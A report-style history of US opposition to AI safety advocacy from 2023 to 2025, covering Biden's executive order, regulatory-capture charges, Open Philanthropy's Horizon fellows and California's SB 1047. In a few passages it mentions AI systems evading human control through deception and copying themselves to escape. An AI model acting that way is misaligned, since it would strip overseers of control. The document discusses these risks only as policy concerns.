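# The political reaction against AI safety influence in the United States, 2023 to 2026

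## Background: what AI safety advocates had won, and how US law on AI is made

The reaction against AI safety influence is the organised opposition that formed in the United States from 2023 against people who warn that advanced AI could cause severe harm and want laws to prevent it. Technology investors, some AI companies, Republican officials, and some researchers and writers took part. They fought state and federal rules on AI, attacked the donors and companies behind those rules and, by 2026, were spending heavily on elections. Participants disagree about the cause. Some say the advocates provoked the opposition by gaining influence. Others say that companies facing regulation and a change of party in the White House would have produced much the same opposition anyway.

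### Who the advocates are

AI safety advocates are the people, nonprofits, funders and companies that press for rules against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They worry, for example, that a system might escape its operators' control, or that someone might use one to make a biological weapon. They include academic researchers, small nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and at least one company, Anthropic, which trains and sells the Claude models and has a large commercial stake in the outcome. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also helped pay for fellows in congressional offices.

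Much of the early money came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar or hour. Its donors had tried electoral politics before AI became a national issue. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran for Congress in Oregon, mainly on pandemic prevention. He had $11 million in support from a political action committee set up by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, but lost the primary. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". The same article described effective altruism as a conservative project that concentrates decisions among a few technocrats. Suspicion of this donor network therefore predates all the AI policy gains described below, and AI companies did not start it.

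Other groups want rules on AI for different reasons. Civil rights organisations object to software that discriminates in hiring or lending. Unions want limits on automation and workplace surveillance, and parents' groups want chatbots kept away from children. Authors, musicians and news publishers want payment for the work that companies use to train their models. A politician who opposes "AI regulation" may be referring to any of these demands.

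The research literature draws a similar line between AI safety and AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) puts misalignment, misuse, loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons under safety, and discrimination, lost privacy and unaccountable decisions under ethics. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety research came partly from Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk, while ethics research came from older studies of how algorithms affect society and grew as deployed systems did visible damage. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers from the two fields and found that racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition appeared only on the ethics side, where labour conditions and the environment were also far more prominent.

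The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics depends partly on definitions. The *International AI Safety Report*, an intergovernmental assessment, counts "systemic risks" as safety matters, and *Whose Safety?* acknowledges that most work on social bias in language models counts as ethics because of how its own rules are written. The two camps have not been reliable allies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds the divide increasingly explicit among prominent figures, although both sides have reason to resist the same commercial pressures. Ethics researchers, who had no product to protect, made some of the sharpest early criticisms of the safety advocates.

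### Gains from May 2023 to the end of 2024

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The statement had no legal effect and proposed no policy, but it made a fringe worry respectable in Washington. It did so with the help of signatories whose companies any resulting law would regulate, a fact critics soon emphasized.

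In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises included testing the security of their systems before release, sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Eight more firms joined on 12 September, when the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already argued in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)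 that the step was valuable but that binding regulation had to follow. Opponents of binding rules could read these remarks as a sign that such rules were coming.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Section 4.2, the part that mattered most to safety advocates, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping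 non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which had until recently been a topic for specialists.

A company had to tell the government its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce settled on a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. At that peak rate, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, so this threshold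 and the 10^26 threshold covered roughly the same small set of firms.

These were reporting duties, and no developer needed a licence to train or release a model. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government itself. Much of the order had little to do with catastrophic risk. Its eight guiding principles included support for workers, such as through collective bargaining, and "advancing equity and civil rights", with a reference to an earlier Biden order on racial equity. Republicans could object to the order for several reasons, only some of which concerned AI safety.

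The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Biden's order had told NIST to write guidelines for testing powerful models, and the Institute took up that work, though the order had not called for an institute by name. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the Institute access to major new models before and after release. Congress had not established the Institute by statute, and the Institute had no power to compel a test or stop a release.

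At the end of 2024, the advocates had a statement, a set of promises, an executive order and a small office. The order's reporting duties drew on the Defense Production Act, but Congress had not written any of these gains into law. A new president could undo the order with a signature, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. The advocates were certainly visible, but it is hard to say how much of this was their doing. The order met several of their concerns, but officials had their own national security reasons for wanting to know about models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

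### Congress, the president and the states

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts also infer preemption where nobody can comply with both laws, where a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. Federal agencies can also preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given them.

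All of these routes depend on Congress. A court can strike down a state law on other constitutional grounds, for instance because it restricts speech or unduly burdens interstate commerce, but only one law at a time. Overriding state AI laws as a class requires a federal statute, and in practice most statutes need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

A president acting alone has less power. Executive orders are directives to officials within the executive branch (Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). They must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute already provides. Biden could demand reports from private companies only because he could invoke the Defense Production Act. No comparable statute lets a president cancel a state's AI law.

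An order can still put pressure on states. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which Trump signed in December 2025, told agencies to find out whether they could attach conditions to their discretionary grants. A state would receive money only if it passed no AI law that conflicted with the order's policy, or if it agreed not to enforce such a law while the grant ran. The state's law would remain valid, and the state would choose between enforcing it and taking the money. Whether an agency may impose such a condition depends on the statute that created the grant, so even this indirect pressure depends on Congress. An order can also tell the Justice Department to sue a state, or ask an agency to consider a national standard under its existing powers.

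Presidents can also use orders to promise restraint. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on a June 2026 order, describes a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to certain frontier models. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

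States became the main lawmakers on AI largely because Congress passed no general AI statute in 2023 or 2024, despite holding hearings and introducing many bills. State laws therefore had almost no federal law to conflict with. States also have broad authority over consumer protection, employment, insurance and crime, the areas where most people first encounter AI. They can act quickly because in most states one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. A law in a market as large as California's can change how a company behaves across the country.

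Few of these early state laws came from AI safety advocates. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, Tennessee protected performers against imitation of their voices, and Utah required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the most prominent state bill on catastrophic risk, the same year. Differing state rules are costly for a company that sells one product in all fifty states, whatever the rules are for, so industry would have had a motive to seek federal preemption even if no one had raised the risk of extinction.

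### When countermovements arise

In a standard sociological account of organised reactions, published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1996, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg proposed three conditions for the rise of a countermovement: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some group, and political allies are available to help the opposition organise. Simin Fadaee sets these out in the theoretical chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), along with Meyer and Staggenborg's observation that opposition is more likely to last when its leaders can present the dispute as part of a larger clash of values. A dispute over freedom, or over who controls a technology, might therefore hold a coalition together for longer than one over reporting thresholds.

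The account fits the AI case imperfectly. Fadaee describes social movements as more organised than crowds but less organised than formal, bureaucratic bodies, whereas both sides of the AI dispute consist largely of companies, foundations and professional advocates. The safer term is "counter-mobilization", meaning organised political action against a movement by people who feel threatened by its aims. Scholars also disagree about whether a countermovement opposes a social change or a rival movement. An investor who fights every AI rule fits the first definition, and one who targets the advocates' donors fits the second.

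A larger difficulty is that the three conditions do not establish what caused the reaction. Almost any fight between an industry and its would-be regulators would involve threatened interests and willing allies. Only the condition about signs of success ties the reaction to what the advocates achieved, and further evidence is needed to show that those signs helped cause it.

### Four tests of the backlash claim

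If the advocates' influence caused the reaction, the reaction should have followed their gains, or at least grown with them. Some opposition can come before a movement's greatest victory and still be backlash, provided that smaller gains came first. In the US abortion conflict, which Staggenborg reviews in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (2024), the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision of 1973 energised opponents of abortion, but they had begun to organise earlier, after several states reformed their laws and a clinic opened in New York in 1970. Even when a reaction comes after the gains, the timing alone proves little about its cause. Trump's election in November 2024 fell between the advocates' main gains and the strongest federal action against AI rules, and it could account for much of that action.

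The test of target is what the opponents tried to stop. An attack on the AI Safety Institute, safety funders or testing requirements for frontier models is good evidence of a reaction to safety advocates. A measure that would void Colorado's discrimination law and Tennessee's voice law along with everything else suggests a general dislike of regulation. Biden's order contained both safety provisions and other kinds of rules, so its repeal alone doesn't show which kind the opponents objected to.

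The test of stated motive relies on the reasons opponents gave, which are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to fake. Staggenborg notes that when the Supreme Court upheld the core of *Roe* in 1992 but allowed new restrictions, both sides quickly claimed to have lost, presumably because a threat brings in supporters. An AI company may likewise gain more from denouncing a shadowy network of donors than from complaining about compliance costs, and an advocate may be flattered to have caused so much alarm. Stated motives are stronger evidence when admitting them hurts the speaker, or when private records match the public statements.

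The hardest question is whether the reaction would have happened without the advocates' influence. The best model for answering it comes from climate politics. Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, studied where organisations opposed to climate action appeared in between 162 and 164 countries from 1990 to 2018. These organisations were more likely to appear in countries with more extensive environmental policies and institutions, but not in those with higher oil rents, higher emissions per person or more industry. This supports the backlash account because it separates the effect of a movement's success from that of the economic interests it threatens.

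It applies only partly to AI. The study records whether such organisations exist, not how much money or power they have, and it does not refute the evidence Furuta and Bromley cite for a link between corporate finance and climate opposition in the United States. A single country over three years also provides too little data for a regression, but smaller comparisons are possible. If the same firms fought just as hard against AI laws that safety advocates had no part in, then commercial interest explains most of the reaction. If they tolerated those laws and spent their money against frontier safety rules, or if people with no commercial stake joined the fight because of who the advocates were, the case for backlash becomes much stronger.

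## The charges of regulatory capture and doomerism, 2023 to 2024

Opposition to AI safety advocates began as an argument, before the United States had any binding rule on advanced AI. Between May and October 2023, critics made three accusations that later campaigns repeated and often merged. They said that large AI companies were exaggerating danger to bring in regulation that would burden their rivals, that a few donors linked to effective altruism were buying access to Congress, and that predictions of catastrophe were unscientific. Any of these could be true without the others, since a company can profit from a correct warning and a donor with no commercial stake can spend heavily on a mistaken idea.

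### Altman asks for a licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded Senator John Kennedy asking each witness what rules they would impose as "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape.

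Altman said he wanted the strictest rules to apply to the leading firms, with lighter rules for startups, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to draw the line was by the amount of computing power used to build a model. He would have preferred to base it on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

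Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who sat beside Altman, warned of regulatory capture at the same hearing, weeks before investors took up the charge. He feared rules that would achieve little except to "keep out the little players", because only big companies could bear the burden. Marcus still wanted more AI regulation, including a safety review before wide release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's.

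Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men about a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, told her he could not understand that position. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency, so licensing had support in both parties at this stage.

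### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, three weeks after the hearing and one week after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

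In the essay, Andreessen accused companies of seeking protection from competition. He divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. He argued that the Bootleggers win such contests and cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as proof, saying that reformers sold it as a cure for banks that were too big to fail, but those banks grew larger. He counted paid AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers, described "AI risk" as a cult with wealthy donors, and called the belief in killer AI "non-scientific". He did not accuse those donors of buying access to Congress.

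He criticized a much wider group than the people this report calls AI safety advocates. He used "doomer" for those who worried about hate speech, misinformation or lost jobs as well as for those who feared extinction. He also described "AI alignment" as the project of people concerned with social harms, although researchers mostly use the term for the problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. A reader who knew the field only from this essay would have thought that civil rights groups and extinction theorists belonged to one movement.

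The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, set out a broader creed of technological progress. 404 Media quoted its claim that impeding AI "is a form of murder" and its list of ideas that Andreessen considered hostile. "Existential risk" came first, but the list also included sustainability, socially responsible investing, "tech ethics" and risk management. Someone who objects to all of these would probably have opposed AI regulation no matter who proposed it. The advocates may have determined when Andreessen spoke up and given him a vivid opponent without creating his view.

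Andreessen also had interests of his own, since his firm stood to gain if startups could compete without heavy compliance costs, and he sat on the board of Meta, one of the largest companies in the field. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate A.I.*, reported that he said in July that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", but that his firm declined to say which companies he meant. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted both large companies and startups to build AI aggressively, and he wanted open-source AI to spread without barriers.

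### How a safety rule can protect incumbents

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry generally acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A favourable rule can be worth a great deal to each firm but cost each consumer too little to be worth fighting. Stigler listed control over the entry of new competitors among the benefits an industry might seek from the state.

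Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. In his example, Baptists and bootleggers both favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists gave the laws a moral justification, and the bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. The two groups did not have to conspire or even speak to each other. Yandle's theory holds whether or not alcohol is harmful, so applying it to AI cannot show whether AI is dangerous.

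A fixed compliance cost would burden small AI companies more than large ones. Suppose a law costs every AI company $2 million a year in staff, audits and legal advice. That is 20% of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 million, and 0.4% for a firm with sales of $500 million. If both firms had a 10% profit margin before the law, the small one would go from earning $1 million to losing $1 million, while the large one would still earn $48 million.

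An exemption for small firms changes the result. The table adds a middle-sized firm and exempts anyone with revenue below $50 million.

| Annual revenue (illustrative) | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $60 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The smallest firm now has a slight advantage over the largest, so the simple version of the capture argument fails. But the middle-sized firm's burden, relative to sales, is still about eight times the large firm's. A company just below the threshold also has a reason to stay there, because if its revenue grew from $49 million to $51 million, the new cost would cancel the whole gain.

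Most proposals to regulate frontier AI, including California's SB 1047 in 2024, have set their thresholds by computing power or training cost rather than revenue. These thresholds exempt the many startups that build products on other companies' models, but they cover a young company with little revenue and a lot of investors' money that tries to train a rival to OpenAI's best system. An incumbent would most like to stop this kind of company, and a venture capital firm might want to fund it.

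Open-source AI also poses a problem that no threshold fully solves. A developer that publishes a model cannot control what others do with it. If a licence made the developer responsible for that use, the developer might stop publishing, and small firms that relied on the free model would lose it even though the law exempted them.

### Whether companies used fear to raise rivals' costs

The capture charge had supporters on the left as well. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench existing monopolies because few companies could cope with it (Bordelon 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, likewise told Politico that limits on who may work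 on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies. Both wanted Congress to deal with bias, misinformation and other harms from systems already in use, and thought that talk of extinction was distracting lawmakers from those harms.

Altman's testimony gives the critics some support. When Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman replied that relatively few companies would be able to make the most advanced models, and that this had dangers but also benefits, because regulators would have fewer firms to watch. An incumbent seeking a protected market might well make the same argument. But Altman also told Welch that regulation should not impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

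Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that critics had the economics backwards. He argued that rules aimed at frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, and so help smaller developers whose less dangerous systems were not covered. Based on the table, Levine appears to be right about a startup far below the threshold, and Raji about a challenger close to it. Politico's article presents the two positions as directly contradictory, though they concern different firms.

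Advocates reply more broadly that large companies mostly lobbied against binding rules, whatever their executives said in public about welcoming oversight. A company risks little by calling for regulation in general terms while Congress is far from passing any. Public positions in 2023 partly support this reply. IBM opposed a new agency at a hearing, and in June the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's statement counts against the capture charge, since Anthropic was among the firms that critics expected to benefit. Still, these two statements don't show what most companies' lobbyists were asking for in private, and a company can sincerely want one rule while opposing many others.

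Licensing could have protected incumbents, as Marcus said in front of Altman. The evidence from 2023 is weaker for the accusation that companies invented or exaggerated danger to get that protection. That accusation needed evidence of their intentions, but Andreessen offered mainly analogies to Prohibition and banking. The leading companies also disagreed about whether they wanted licensing. The accusation persisted, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made it against Anthropic in October 2025.

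### The Horizon fellows and Open Philanthropy's money

Brendan Bordelon's Politico article of 13 October 2023 moved attention from companies to donors. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Bordelon said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created in 2022".

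Horizon placed fellows with senators who were leading work on AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had chosen the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young as his main partners on AI. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who was drafting a licensing framework with the Republican Josh Hawley. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at think tanks.

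The fellowships were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending in this area. The exact cost of the first cohort comes from the funder's own grant record, Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, and the other sums come from Politico.

| Recipient | Amount | Date and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million and $42 million | Before its launch in 2019, and in 2021 |
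| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017, for safety work, according to Open Philanthropy |
| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million and $10 million | April 2023 for AI risk, and May 2023 for biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| First cohort of policy fellows | $2,869,940 | January 2022, for placements in AI or biosecurity policy |

Personal ties strengthened the suspicion. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had just joined a trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

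Federal law lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government, but two ethics specialists objected to this arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He thought using an intermediary looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from.

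Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Both men pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science fund similar fellows. Levine also said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz pledged to return any profit from his investment to philanthropy.

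Some of these replies were incomplete. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total beyond the first grant. Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The same document said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The passage suggests that the organisers hoped to attract people who thought as they did, though it doesn't amount to a test of belief.

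### Whether the donors bought influence

Relaying the story, Fortune (2023) described an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" goes too far, because Good Ventures' record of the grant names AI policy as its purpose, and Politico took many of its details from Horizon's own website. Still, a Senate staff member might not have known who paid a colleague, and Skaggs's demand for disclosure was reasonable whether or not anyone meant to hide anything.

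The fellows' access to Senate offices is well documented, but there is much less evidence that they affected legislation. Heinrich's office said that its fellow worked under senior staff, and Young's said that its fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, the semiconductor and research law. Offices have good reason to play down an outsider's role, and Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that fellows would help to draft legislation. But Bordelon did not identify a provision that a fellow had inserted or a senator whose position a fellow had changed.

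His better evidence of a deliberate campaign was an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, described a detailed licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties. Alstott asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the document was unfinished and that Open Philanthropy's grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Whatever his reasons for discretion, Alstott was promoting the policy that critics feared, and his audience was the people who would have to draft it, but Congress never passed it.

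Zwetsloot attributed the demand for fellows to Congress's lack of technical staff, which leaves offices dependent on outsiders, including corporate lobbyists. Bordelon reported that both supporters and critics of the network accepted this explanation. The fellows' influence could also outlast their one or two years in an office. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic assessment for donors, reported that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge presented this as a success, though a critic would object to it.

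A later Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, cited more than half a dozen sceptical researchers who thought the network was distorting the debate. One critic called the money for AI policy staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, tried to map all the funding by tracing grants from effective altruist donors to organisations concerned with existential risk. She later estimated the total at more than $1 billion.

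Weiss-Blatt's figure is good evidence that the field depended on a few rich people, but it is a poor measure of political spending. It combines several years of grants and counts technical research and university work along with advocacy, so comparing it with one company's annual lobbying bill would be misleading. Companies are richer, but that is not a reason to ignore the figure, since a few million dollars can pay for a lot of staff time in a Congress that is short of experts.

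The donor charge also became partisan. The fellows had worked for both Republicans and Democrats, and the network's harshest academic critic in Politico's report had co-written a Biden White House document. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, nevertheless described the organisation in its summary of the report as "left-wing billionaire-backed". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated the Horizon story for conservative readers.

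In a later essay, Andreessen's firm, a16z, gave the advocates' influence as its reason for building a political programme. It described oversight campaigns as often a "well-funded effort to tilt the playing field" against newcomers. The statement fits the backlash account, but the firm risked nothing by making it, since an investor looks better defending small companies from a cartel than defending its own portfolio.

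### Whether the predicted catastrophe is unscientific

Andreessen conceded that he had to answer people's arguments as well as attack their motives. He asked what observation would prove the extinction hypothesis false, and how anyone would know that the danger was near. He also called the idea a category error, writing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no wants and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Venkatasubramanian, who shared almost none of Andreessen's politics, described the focus on cataclysmic risk as "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely such claims were to come true.

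The extinction statement was easy to criticize in this way because its single sentence gave no probability, date or mechanism. No experiment can test a forecast of human extinction, and if the forecast has no deadline, years without a catastrophe can't disprove it. Advocates who used such a forecast to argue for costly rules owed the public a better account of their evidence than a list of famous signatories.

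The objection is weaker against the specific dangers the proposed rules addressed. Developers can test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, find flaws in software or copy itself to another machine. Altman proposed such tests to the Senate and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, including for dangerous capabilities, before releasing it. A failed test would answer part of Andreessen's question about how to recognise a danger zone, though it would not prove that extinction was coming.

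His toaster argument is also too weak to support his conclusion. A chess program is not alive and has no feelings about winning, yet it reliably chooses moves that defeat its opponent. The advocates worried that a far more capable system might pursue a badly chosen objective in a similar way. Whether software has wants is also irrelevant if the danger is a person who uses it to make a weapon.

Andreessen's own predictions were no easier to test. His claim that technology does not destroy jobs "and never will" also had no deadline. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus called the October essay a declaration rather than science and complained that it ignored both disasters such as Chernobyl and thalidomide and the rules that make flying safe.

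Venkatasubramanian had a more practical worry, that Congress would give AI only one burst of attention and waste it on remote dangers. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts could study catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. Biden's executive order tried to address both. Congress passed no general law on either, so it is hard to argue that talk of extinction produced legislation at the expense of civil rights.

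## California's SB 1047 and the repeal of Biden's AI order, 2024 to February 2025

In California, AI safety advocates came close to winning a binding law for the first time. On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Congress, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Three groups sponsored the bill, which meant promoting it and helping Wiener with it. They were the youth organisation Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that published the extinction statement. The bill gave opponents a specific proposal to fight, and safety advocates had openly called for it.

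### What the bill would have required

Wiener changed the bill several times. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Biden's executive order used the same number of operations but had no minimum cost. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model would have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

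The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included the same scale of loss from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. The bill did not hold developers responsible for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

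Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026 and report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

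The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which had no such cap, or a court order to stop the conduct. In deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of other companies that had built similarly powerful models.

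Much of the later dispute was about models whose weights anyone can download. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights would not have had to recall them. But it would still have had to test what other people might do by modifying the model.

### The "Little Tech" campaign

The California Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Until then it "wasn't garnering much attention", according to *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), a podcast episode from Andreessen's firm, a16z. Opposition grew once the bill looked likely to pass, as the backlash account predicts. But Midha and Harris also called it the tip of an iceberg of more than 600 AI bills around the country, so the firm was worried about much more than the regulation of catastrophic risk.

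In June 2024, Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, made the firm's main objection in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. He complained that the bill regulated models themselves and made developers liable for what others did with them. If that liability led Meta to stop giving away its Llama models, the startups that relied on them would suffer too.

On 5 July the firm's founders named this argument in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which defined "Little Tech" as startups, in contrast to the incumbents of Big Tech, and called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They used the phrase to turn the 2023 charge of regulatory capture into a political programme with a sympathetic constituency. The phrase described the firm itself less well, since Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and both a16z and Y Combinator, the best-known investor in new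 startups, owned stakes in OpenAI, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out.

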